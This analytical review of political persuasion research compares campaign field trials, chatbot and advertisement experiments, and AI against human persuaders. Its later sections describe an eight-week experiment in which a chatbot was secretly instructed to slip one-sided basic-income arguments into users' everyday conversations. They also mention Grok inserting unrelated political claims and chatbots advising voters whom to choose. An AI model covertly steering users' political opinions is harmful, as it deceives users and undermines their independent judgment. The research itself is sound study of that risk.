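Opposing campaigns can't have produced these results by cancelling each other out, which is how people sometimes explain weak campaign effects. Each campaign contacted voters chosen at random, and the opposing campaign didn't know who they were, so its messages reached contacted and uncontacted voters alike. The contact itself made no difference on average.

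Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by the end of a general election, voters have little left to learn that would change their choice. The news has already covered the main arguments, and the party label settles the matter for most people. A Republican who hears about a Democrat's policies will usually disagree with them anyway. The explanation predicts that campaigns should do better where these conditions don't hold, and the evidence broadly agrees:

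- In primaries and ballot measures, where the ballot offers no party label to choose by, campaign contact can change votes.
- Contact many months before a general election often has an immediate effect, but the effect fades before people vote. The same methods usually have no immediate effect close to election day.
- Campaigns have occasionally changed votes in general elections when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the other side invested heavily in finding voters who might care.

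Working America ran experiments early in the campaign to find persuadable voters, then sent canvassers to the kinds of people who had responded. Kalla and Broockman (2017) estimate in *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* that, in one state, this gained 5.6 more votes in the presidential race per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and experience. Even when the average effect is zero, the effect on a carefully chosen group can therefore be useful, although the method worked only in some elections.

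Canvassers have had more success changing attitudes that aren't tied to a choice between candidates. In their study of AI and expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues cite two papers by Broockman and Kalla as evidence that long conversations can durably change political attitudes. *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016) reports a door-to-door experiment, and *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (2020) reports three field experiments. Most conversational AI experiments have also dealt with issues, so these canvassing studies are in some ways a better match for them than the general-election trials.

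### How much of a survey effect reaches the field

The survey and field results for advertising don't necessarily conflict. Survey participants are told to watch the ad closely and answer questions about a minute after it ends, while voters at home may look away and then have days or weeks to forget it.

For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%, so this estimate is very uncertain.

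Applying the median to Hewitt and colleagues' presidential result reduces it from 0.8 percentage points to about 0.1. A simple field experiment would need between three and four million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Almost no field trial could distinguish it from zero, yet it could still decide a very close election if the advertisement reached millions of people. Hewitt and colleagues also expect effects to be much smaller in the field, but large enough in total for the choice of advertisement to matter.

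### Is a chatbot four times as persuasive as an advertisement?

*AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, reports that Lin and colleagues' pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris in about six minutes, and that this was roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. An average advertisement would therefore have an effect of about one point, which fits the survey results above.

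This comparison is fair in some respects. The chatbot and advertising experiments both took place in surveys where people had to pay attention, and both measured opinions immediately afterward, so neither condition gives the chatbot an obvious advantage.

However, the 3.9-point figure covers only voters who initially favoured the other candidate, while the advertising averages include everyone. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* gives almost four points for the opposite pairing, Harris voters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot. Either way, the figure excludes people whose chatbot supported the candidate they already favoured, and those conversations had little effect.

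The advertising and chatbot experiments also have different baselines. The advertising experiments compared viewers with people who saw no campaign advertisement. Lin and colleagues' American experiment had no control conversation, so the 3.9 points may include ordinary drift in people's answers or the effect of the opposing chatbot.

Finally, the studies asked different questions. Lin and colleagues asked people for their preference between Harris and Trump on a single scale, so answers could shift because people thought better of Harris or worse of Trump. Coppock and colleagues asked about one candidate at a time. Stated votes are easier to compare because every team asked some version of the same question.

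The table repeats the comparison for all voters. Two of its chatbot rows show half the gap between people who talked with opposing chatbots, which assumes that each chatbot contributed equally. The last row uses the changes in stated votes from before to after the chat, which Lin and colleagues report as 2.1 percentage points for the pro-Harris chatbot and 1.4 for the pro-Trump one.

| Comparison | Chatbot | Advertisement | Ratio |
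|---|---|---|---|
| AEI's figures: opponents' preferences against an average advertisement | 3.9 | About 1 | About 4 |
| All voters, opinion of candidates on a 0–100 scale (half the gap) | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| All voters, stated vote in percentage points (half the gap) | 1.1 to 1.5 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| All voters, stated vote in percentage points (before to after) | 1.4 to 2.1 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 1.8 to 3.0 |

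For American voters as a whole, the chatbots were probably somewhat more persuasive than an advertisement, and perhaps twice as persuasive. The advertising effects are too small and uncertain to give a precise ratio.

The original claim may still be roughly right for voters who oppose the candidate. Coppock and colleagues found no clear difference in how Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to advertisements. If an advertisement moves these voters by about one point, as it does everyone else, a chatbot that moves them by nearly four points has a large advantage with the people a campaign finds hardest to reach. It would have little advantage with the candidate's own supporters.

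A chatbot also takes far more of a person's time. Campaign advertisements usually last 30 or 60 seconds, so someone could watch at least six of them during a six-minute chat. Per minute of attention, a one-point effect from a one-minute advertisement is larger than a 3.9-point effect from a six-minute chat. Six advertisements would probably have less than six times the effect of one, since the later ones would add less. But a campaign choosing between the two would have to consider how much of people's time it can get, as well as how much it can persuade them in that time.

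In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues told a referee that they had added a passage to their discussion acknowledging that the dialogues' effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional political advertisements, particularly in the US presidential race. In the next round of review, the referee still asked them to soften the phrase "meaningfully more persuasive than traditional ads".

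The cautious wording fits the American result better than the others. In Canada, half the gap in stated votes was between 4 and 5 percentage points. That is about twice the effect of the average advertisement in the 2018 American races, which had the highest of the advertising averages. The Canadian experiment didn't include any advertisements, so this comparison is across countries.

### Chatbots and videos in the same experiment

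Comparing numbers from separate studies is risky because the participants, questions and settings all differ. A better method is to randomly assign people to a chatbot, a video or neither, and ask everyone the same questions. Chen and colleagues did this in two experiments for their 2025 paper and found no advantage for the chatbot.

In December 2024, researchers recruited 5,198 people for an experiment on whether immigrants living in the United States illegally should pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition. One group watched a three-minute video of a teacher describing students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status, which the researchers chose because it had worked especially well in earlier research. Other groups talked with a chatbot based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Drawing on training materials from the canvassing experiments that had changed attitudes, the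 researchers instructed the chatbot to listen, acknowledge feelings, build rapport and answer objections.

Compared with an unrelated video, the chatbot moved people 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the teacher moved them 0.35. Both are about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Their effects were still about equal five weeks later. It made no difference whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or a human.

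Three minutes is long for a political advertisement, so the second experiment used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It covered immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, with 5,267 participants and a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The chatbot and the advertisements won over about the same share of people. On the full five-point scale, the advertisements were slightly more persuasive, by 0.06 points.

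The results changed with later models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 in August 2025. Newer models have since replaced all four. On the immigration question, the chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a 30–60 second video. Each model did better than the video.

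The same paper reports a bigger advantage for chatbots on the minimum wage, 13.6 percentage points against 5.9 for the advertisement, but this comparison is much weaker evidence. A technical fault replaced the minimum-wage video with a blank page, so the researchers used the advertisement's effect from their 2025 study. That effect was originally 9.7 percentage points, but fell to 5.9 when they reweighted the earlier participants to resemble the new ones. The chatbots were 2.3 times as persuasive as the advertisement using the adjusted figure, but only 1.4 times using the original, which is close to the 1.5 for immigration.

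The immigration result is the best single estimate of a chatbot's advantage over a short political video. The advantage is real but much smaller than fourfold. The video's effect was close to the 13-percentage-point effect of the teacher's three-minute video on the same question, so the change since 2024 came from the chatbots.

Chen and colleagues concluded that gains in the models' general abilities had made them more persuasive. The newer chatbots may instead have been more persuasive because they wrote more. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words per conversation in August 2025, compared with 258 and 281 in the earlier experiments. By comparison, a one-minute video contains perhaps 150 spoken words. The researchers changed the models, the instructions and the amount of text at the same time, so their results can't separate these explanations.

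### Chatbots against human persuaders

Videos can't reply, so the closest comparison for a chatbot is a person in the same chat window. Hackenburg and colleagues made this comparison with British participants on ten political issues. Participants chatted by text with either a human or an AI that argued for a policy, except for a control group, which had a neutral conversation. The typical persuasive conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI.

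The researchers made an unusual effort to recruit and motivate good human persuaders. They selected the best tenth of 1,154 people from a four-round persuasion tournament. They also hired debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours, and the best performer could win £1,000. The professional canvassers came from the firm that took part in the donation experiment, and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

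| Persuader | Number of people | Effect compared with control (scale points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | – | About 14 |

The AI was about twice as persuasive as the canvassers and three times as persuasive as ordinary people, and it led on each of the ten issues. The highest of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was 9.9 points, for a coached debater.

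The coaching lasted about eight hours. Debaters could talk with the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had shifted people's views, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only about a point, which could have been due to chance.

These comparisons avoid most of the problems with the fourfold claim. The human and AI persuaders addressed the same issues with the same kind of participant, and the researchers measured both effects immediately afterwards on the same scale. The AI also outperformed the canvassers in the donation experiment.

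### Why the AI won

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. To test how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI persuaders write messages about as long as a debater's and wait about as long before replying.

Without its extra speed and length, the AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters, the most persuasive human group. The estimated difference was zero, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6 points. The restriction cut the AI's effect by a little under a third, but the effect was still nearly 10 points, well above the canvassers' and twice that of random laypeople.

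The researchers think the extra text works because it contains more information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well, and participants were poor at noticing false claims. Restricting the AI also lowered participants' enjoyment of the conversation, but by less than it lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned.

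However, the restriction changed speed, length and information together, so the experiment can't show that the claims themselves persuaded people. Long replies may impress people or leave them less time to think of objections. Chen and colleagues' 2026 results also suggest that more facts don't always make a chatbot more persuasive. Instructions to rely on information made no overall difference in their experiments. The instructions seemed to make Claude and Grok more persuasive and OpenAI's models less persuasive. Conversations that relied more on sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others.

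The restricted comparison makes sense for judging whether an AI argues better than a skilled human, because it gives both the same time and space. But a campaign has no reason to slow its chatbot down, so the unrestricted figure better describes what a campaign could do with one.

The human persuaders also had handicaps they might not face in a real campaign. They could not paste in prepared answers, and had to wait for their partner's reply before they started typing. Canvassers also do much of their work in person, where a voice, a face and good manners may matter more. The experiment shows that AI is better at persuading strangers by text, a channel through which US campaigns now send billions of messages in each election cycle.

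### The same canvassers at the door

British canvassers moved people's opinions by 6.9 points in a study that paid its participants, but the average effect of canvassing in Kalla and Broockman's American general-election trials was zero. The British canvassers argued for policies, while the American ones mostly tried to change votes for candidates whose party everyone knew. The paid participants also stayed for a long conversation and gave their opinion as soon as it ended.

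Researchers who doubt that chatbots threaten elections can reasonably cite this gap. If a method's effect nearly vanishes when it is used at the doorstep instead of in a survey, an AI's lead over that method in a survey is weak evidence of how many votes the AI would win. Velez and colleagues' much weaker result for arguments slipped into ordinary conversations also supports this doubt.

Good evidence also supports the opposing view. Surveys overstate the effects of chatbots, but they also overstate the effects of advertisements and human persuaders, and recent chatbots have outperformed both under the same conditions. If every method's effect shrank by the same proportion in ordinary life, chatbots would still be the most persuasive of the three.

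No evidence yet shows that the reduction would be the same. An advertisement can interrupt a programme that someone wanted to watch, whereas a voter has to agree to talk with a chatbot. But those who do agree may pay closer attention than people waiting for an advertisement to end.

Whether chatbots can do better than canvassers in general elections also depends on why canvassing fails there. If canvassers can't supply enough information in a short visit, a chatbot that makes 37 claims in a conversation might succeed. But if Kalla and Broockman are right that voters have already heard what matters and follow their party, more claims would make little difference. The American chatbot experiment fits their explanation better. Lin and colleagues ran it between late August and early November 2024, and even with a paid audience that answered immediately, each chatbot moved the average voter by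 only about 1.4 points.

Chatbots are therefore more likely to change results in primaries and ballot measures, where ordinary campaigning already has measurable effects. Consistent with this, the chatbot experiments produced shifts several times larger on the Massachusetts ballot measure than in the presidential race.

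## From paid conversations to ordinary chatbot use

In nearly all the chatbot experiments, researchers paid people to talk about politics. Outside a study, people mostly use chatbots for work, homework and household matters, and a chatbot has little chance to change someone's view of a policy that never comes up. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote in their large British study that it was unclear how far people would choose to hold demanding political discussions with an AI.

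### Receiving a message and accepting it

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Receiving a message means coming across it and paying enough attention to understand it. The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance of receiving it times the chance of accepting it once received. If half the public receives an argument and a tenth of those people accept it, it changes the minds of 5% of the public.

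People who follow politics closely receive the most political messages, but they know enough to recognise and reject arguments that conflict with their views. People who ignore politics might be easier to persuade, but few messages reach them. A paid experiment has both groups hold the same kind of conversation with a chatbot, including many people who would never have started one.

In 1959, the psychologist Carl Hovland wrote about why experiments found more persuasion than surveys of ordinary life. Experimenters often found that a message changed the views of a third to a half of its audience. A well-known survey of voters in the 1940 US presidential election found that only about 5% changed their positions during the campaign.

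Hovland argued that both findings could be right. Experimenters had a captive audience, while people in ordinary life mostly choose messages they already agree with. Experimenters also tended to measure opinions right after the message and to pick issues on which opinions could change. Survey researchers asked weeks or months later about deep-rooted attitudes, such as party preference.

All of this applies to chatbots, but comparing separate studies can't show how much each difference matters, because the people, issue and timing also differ. Velez and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing a typical paid conversation and ordinary chatbot use on the same issue, with participants from the same pool.

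### The eight-week experiment

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. Grok's insertions were obvious, but a company could instruct its chatbot to insert arguments more subtly. Such a chatbot might be more persuasive than the ones in paid experiments, because its users would know and trust it and would see its arguments repeatedly.

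To test this, Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode. It ran on two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. In the summer of 2026 they emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences. For the first four weeks everyone used an ordinary version, and the researchers paid them to do tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims.

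The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups:

| Group | People | Chatbot during the eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Argued against their view on basic income when an opening arose | Neutral topic |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | Neutral topic |
| Single overt chat | 632 | Ordinary | Open argument against their view on basic income |

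Participants in every group earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. They chose what to talk about.

In the stealth group, the researchers told the chatbot to watch for conversations that already touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. In those conversations, it was supposed to mention basic income in passing and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. If there was no natural opening, it was supposed to leave the subject out. Another model checked whether each insertion read naturally, and the service deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

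Participants answered questions about basic income twice in the final survey, before and after the embedded chat. Their first answers measured the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion, and their second measured the effect of one overt chat. About 81% of each group responded, so uneven dropout is unlikely to have distorted the comparison.

### How often the topic came up

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. So they put an economic news story in every user's daily digest and added suggested conversation topics about money and the economy to the home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had held at least one conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. Reaching that level at the earlier pace would have taken another 11 weeks.

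The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, partly because it had few opportunities to do so. The researchers had chosen the topic for its links to everyday life, but everyday questions about money and work made up only 4.5% of conversations on the service, and economic problems 1.8%. The chatbot would have had even fewer opportunities to raise more prominent political issues. The war in Iran came up in 0.7% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

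Each participant had about 18 conversations that, according to an automated classifier, could have led to the topic of basic income. The stealth chatbot mentioned it in only 11% of them. A company could therefore reach more people by having its chatbot raise a topic more often, even if users talked about the same things as before, though they would be more likely to notice.

### The effect on opinions

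The stealth instructions shifted opinions by 0.034 SD toward the side the chatbot argued. This is an intent-to-treat effect, averaged over everyone assigned to the instructions, including people who never encountered the topic. The 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 0.069. The result narrowly passed the preregistered one-sided test, and weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect.

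In other units, the shift was 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Coppock and colleagues found almost exactly the same average effect of campaign advertisements on candidate ratings in 2016.

A single overt chat moved opinions about ten times as much, by 0.36 SD, which is equivalent to 21 percentage points in a yes-or-no vote. The participants and the issue were the same, so neither Hovland's point about easy issues nor a difference in the audience can explain the gap.

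The audience probably affects the size of the overt chats' effect. Before the main study, Velez and colleagues tested overt chats about basic income on 1,000 people from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The effect was 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. Registered voters recruited by email moved much less. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but the contrast is a reason to be careful with results from people who take surveys regularly.

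In overt chats, people who had supported basic income moved more than opponents, by 0.42 SD compared with 0.22 SD. Under stealth persuasion, the estimate was larger for opponents, at 0.057 SD compared with 0.022 SD for supporters.

The way the chatbot delivered its arguments could plausibly explain this. A case for basic income was easier to work into a conversation than a case against it, so opponents averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned the policy and supporters averaged 1.8. When the chatbot did argue against basic income, it often acknowledged the benefits first. Supporters may therefore have been easier to persuade but harder to expose to opposing arguments. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the stealth estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance.

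### The effect on people who received the message

An average that includes people who never encountered the topic understates the effect on those who did. Comparing people in the stealth group who encountered the topic with those who didn't would be misleading, because people who discuss money with a chatbot may differ in many other ways. The standard solution is to compare only the randomly assigned groups.

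Suppose that assignment to the stealth group makes no difference to people who never receive the persuasion. The whole average effect must then come from those who receive it because of their assignment, called compliers. Among people who took the final survey, assignment raised the share who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the complier average causal effect:

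0.034 SD ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The 51% figure is lower than the 60% who encountered any mention of basic income because some mentions did not argue the assigned side. If those mentions also moved people, the effect per person reached was smaller, about 0.06 SD when dividing by 0.60. The method also assumes that being in the stealth group did not keep anyone from having a persuasive conversation they would otherwise have had. This is a safe assumption, since fewer than 1% of people in the other two groups had one.

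Rarity alone therefore can't explain the weak result. If everyone the stealth chatbot reached had moved as much as people in the overt chat, the average would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD. The actual average was less than a fifth of that. Rarity accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and a weaker effect on the people reached accounts for the remaining factor of about five. The estimate of that weaker effect, 0.07 SD, is rough, with a confidence interval from zero to 0.14, but even 0.14 is well below the overt chat's 0.36.

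The stealth messages were much weaker. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences naming basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. The stealth chatbot also spread its words over several weeks. People who had at least one persuasive conversation averaged 2.7 of them, or roughly 150 words on the subject in total. By this rough count, they read about 70% as many words on basic income as people in the overt chat, but their views moved only a fifth as much.

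So the number of words probably isn't the whole explanation either. In an overt chat, the chatbot makes one argument after another and answers objections. Users can easily skim past a sentence or two about basic income in a reply about a tax form.

Timing may matter too, because people in the overt chat answered the questions right afterwards, while many in the stealth group had last seen an argument weeks before. Among participants who had an opening for the topic within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect on compliers was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. When Velez and colleagues widened the window to seven days, the estimate fell to 0.09 SD.

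This is weak evidence, because participants' own behaviour determined which group they were in and the researchers ran the analysis after seeing the main result. The average effect on everyone with an opening in the last seven days was 0.059 SD. For the whole sample to average 0.034, the remaining 700 or so people must have moved slightly in the opposite direction on average, which is more likely to be noise than a real effect.

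The researchers also checked whether people who received more persuasion changed their opinions more. They replayed each participant's earlier conversations to predict how often the stealth chatbot would have an opportunity to persuade. The third of participants with the most predicted opportunities later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect on opinions was no larger in the first group.

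Velez and colleagues take this as further evidence that the message did little to persuade the people who received it. But if every persuasive conversation had the same small effect, the difference between the two thirds would be only about 0.03 SD, too small for a study of this size to detect reliably. The complier calculation is better evidence for their conclusion.

### What users noticed

Stealth persuasion also made people view the chatbot less favorably. Compared with the control group, people in the stealth group rated it 0.13 SD higher on trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD higher on seeming biased. They were 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it to a friend and 0.11 SD less inclined to keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that manipulation could drive customers away, which would discourage companies from trying it.

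The evidence for that argument is weak. All four differences were small and only just statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People in the stealth group trusted the chatbot no less than the others did, and they sent about as many messages. Their payments depended on holding ten conversations a week, an incentive ordinary customers don't have, so the study can't show how many people would have left without it.

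Users would probably like a chatbot less if it persuaded more forcefully. The researchers took the opening messages of 437 stealth conversations, generated new replies under the overt instructions, and scored these and the original stealth replies with a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The stealth reply scored higher in 67% of pairs, and in 80% of the pairs where the overt reply brought up basic income. These are predicted preferences for single replies, and nobody has shown how well they predict whether a customer would leave.

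### What a determined company might achieve

Several features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. The payments encouraged people to use the chatbot, and the added news story and suggested topics steered them toward the economy. The same instructions would probably have had less effect on unpaid users discussing a more polarised issue.

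Other features suggest the opposite. The researchers limited the chatbot to a sentence or two. They used only written instructions and did not train the models to be more persuasive, although Hackenburg and colleagues had shown that such training works. Participants had known the chatbot for only four weeks when the stealth persuasion began, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive material.

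A company could also favour one side across many issues, which would give its chatbot far more chances to persuade people than favouring one side on a single policy. Velez and colleagues reply that outside auditors could detect a broad slant more easily, because it would show up in many more answers. That is a reasonable argument about detection, but it leaves open how far such a slant would move opinions, which an experiment on one policy can't measure.

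The limit on how much the chatbot could say may be the most important of these features. A July 2026 pilot study on the same service shows what a chatbot with hidden instructions can do when users are already discussing its subject. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that argued that social media is good for mental health or to one that gave a balanced account, then paid both groups to discuss social media. The first chatbot's instructions let it argue for its position throughout the conversation, and participants did not know that either version favored one side.

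The one-sided chatbot shifted opinions by 0.17 SD compared with the balanced one. This is roughly half the effect of the overt chat about basic income, and more than twice the estimated effect on people whom the stealth chatbot reached. These ratios are approximate because the issues and comparison groups differ, but the pilot suggests that hiding the intent to persuade does not by itself make persuasion weak. A company's best opportunity would be with users who bring up the subject themselves, so the risk depends partly on how often they do.

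### How often people discuss elections with chatbots

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which analysed 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 0.51% of US conversations on Anthropic's consumer app were about elections or voting. About 0.01%, or one in 10,000, were requests for advice on whom or what to vote for. That is only about 25 conversations in a sample of this size, so the 0.01% figure is rough.

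According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of US conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share. Velez and colleagues used the September figures when they called such conversations rare. That description is accurate for most of the year but less so for the last hours of a campaign, when an immediate effect has little time to fade before people vote. Many of the Election Day questions were probably practical, such as where to vote.

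Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an independent newsletter analysis of data released by Anthropic, put politics at about half a percent of US conversations in April and May 2026, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In eight states that held primaries in May, the political share rose by about 20% compared with 22 states that voted later.

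The table shows how much the result depends on the definition and the date.

| Source and period | What it counts | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Free Systems, April–May | Politics as the main subject | About 0.5% |
| Anthropic, late September | Any politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Anthropic, late September | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Velez and colleagues, August–September | The 2026 midterms | 0.74% |
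| Anthropic, Election Day | Any politics, broadly defined | About 10% |
| Anthropic, Election Day | Elections or voting | More than 5% |

*US conversations with Claude, except for Velez and colleagues' row, which covers their own service.*

The share of users who discuss a topic can be much higher than any of these figures, because someone who has dozens of conversations a month may discuss an election in just one of them. In the basic income experiment, the stealth chatbot raised the topic in 3.4% of conversations, but 60% of participants encountered it because they averaged about 65 conversations each over the eight weeks.

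The same arithmetic applies to elections. If 0.51% of conversations are about elections, 1,000 people with 65 conversations each will have about 330 election conversations in total. So at most about a third of these people will have discussed an election with a chatbot, and the true share will be lower because some will have done so several times.

Surveys directly measure the share of people who ask chatbots for election information. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports the Pew Research Center's finding that 8% of US adults were doing so in October. Most of them had looked for information about candidates or issues. About half of adults use chatbots, so this is roughly one user in six.

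Other polls used different questions and got different results. In a June Rainey Center poll reported by the newsletter Anchor Change, 9% of voters said they had ever used AI to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a May poll in which 15% of registered voters said they planned to get political information from chatbots. Some of them may not follow through by November, so the 15% doesn't necessarily conflict with Pew's 8%.

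Reports of such percentages can easily confuse the share of chatbot users with the share of all adults. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) cites a June Pew survey as finding that about 42% of chatbot users search for information with them. States United's *AI and Elections* describes what appears to be the same result as about four in ten adults. If only half of adults use chatbots, 42% of users is about 21% of adults, roughly half the share in the States United version.

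The conversation data also come almost entirely from Claude, whose users may differ from those of ChatGPT or Gemini, so the data can't show how often people discuss elections with chatbots in general.

### Voters who ask for advice

Some voters give a chatbot as much attention as paid participants in an experiment do. NPR described Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He told it his political principles and asked how closely the candidates matched them. ChatGPT responded that it shouldn't try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote, but that it could help him judge candidates by criteria he chose.

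Chatbots sometimes tell users whom to vote for. In a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a liberal Democrat asked Claude how to use her vote for mayor to stop a Republican candidate. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another Democrat, Nithya Raman. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, also reported that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong.

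Velez and colleagues expect that political conversations with chatbots mostly attract people who follow politics closely, who are usually the hardest to persuade. This is Zaller's argument, and it is convincing for a presidential race. But even a committed partisan may know nothing about the candidates for a local judgeship. Anthropic found that users were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or deciding how to vote in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters who have no opinion and ask a chatbot for one have little reason to resist its answer.

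A biased chatbot could therefore have a larger effect in these conversations than in the stealth experiment, perhaps closer to the effects in paid experiments. These conversations are a small share of all chatbot use, but they involve people who are about to vote.

The paid experiments are an imperfect guide to ordinary chatbot use. Researchers instructed the persuasive chatbots in those studies to argue for one side, but commercial chatbots usually have no such instructions. They may tell users what they want to hear. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select information that reinforces a person's existing leanings. This could make voters more certain of their choices without moving the average toward either candidate.

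People can also receive AI-written political information without opening a chatbot. Caucus AI expected many more voters to see it in the summaries Google shows with its search results. These summaries may influence voters even without a conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' British study, a 200-word message had about two-thirds of the effect of a nine-minute chat. But those messages argued for one side, and their readers had agreed to take part in a study.

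### Campaigns that start the conversation

Campaigns can start chatbot conversations with voters themselves. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that a growing number of midterm campaigns were using chatbots to text with voters. Campaigns give the chatbot approved material and instructions. It can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds.

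A campaign chatbot resembles the paid experiments much more closely than stealth persuasion does. The chatbot can introduce the subject itself and argue for as long as the voter keeps replying. A campaign also has less reason to hide its aims than a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot, since voters expect campaigns to try to persuade them.

Texting a voter doesn't guarantee that they receive the message in Zaller's sense, because they can delete it unread or stop replying after one answer. The complier calculation can be reversed to get the average effect across everyone texted. To use invented numbers, if 5% of them hold a real conversation and it moves them by seven scale points, the average effect is 0.35 points. A campaign would therefore need to know its reply rate as well as its chatbot's persuasiveness. The people who reply may also be unusually interested in politics or already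 sympathetic to the candidate, so an effect measured on paid participants could be a poor guide to the effect on them.

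## Whether effects fade or build up over repeated conversations

Most chatbot experiments measure the effect of a single conversation, but a regular user may have hundreds a year. A small average effect could become a large one if the shifts from repeated persuasive conversations added up. If each shift faded before the next conversation, people's views would be about the same after the tenth as after the first.

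### Why small effects might add up

The best-known argument that small effects accumulate comes from baseball. In *A variance explanation paradox* (1985), the psychologist Robert Abelson calculated that a batter's skill explains about a third of one per cent of the variance in whether he gets a hit in a single turn at bat, equivalent to a correlation of 0.06. When Abelson asked psychologists to guess the figure, their median answer was 25%.

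A small difference in skill adds up over a baseball season. A player who gets a hit 29.5% of the time looks much like one who gets a hit 24.5% of the time if you watch each bat once, but over 550 turns at bat, the better player gets about 27 more hits.

Funder and Ozer (2019) used this reasoning in *Evaluating effect size in psychological research* to propose new labels for effect sizes. They called a correlation of 0.05 very small for explaining single events but potentially consequential over time, and a correlation of 0.20 medium. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the overt chat about basic income had an effect equivalent to a correlation of about 0.18, close to medium. The eight weeks of stealth persuasion had an effect equivalent to 0.017, well below 0.05, the smallest value Funder and Ozer labeled.

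Opinions can drift back, which weakens the analogy with hits. A season's hit total can only rise, but a person whose opinion moved five points in March may be back where they started by June.

Anvari, Kievit and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly in *Not all effects are indispensable* that researchers who defend a small effect by saying it will accumulate need to show that it does, because other processes can cancel the effect. People may get used to a message and stop responding, or other influences may push them the opposite way.

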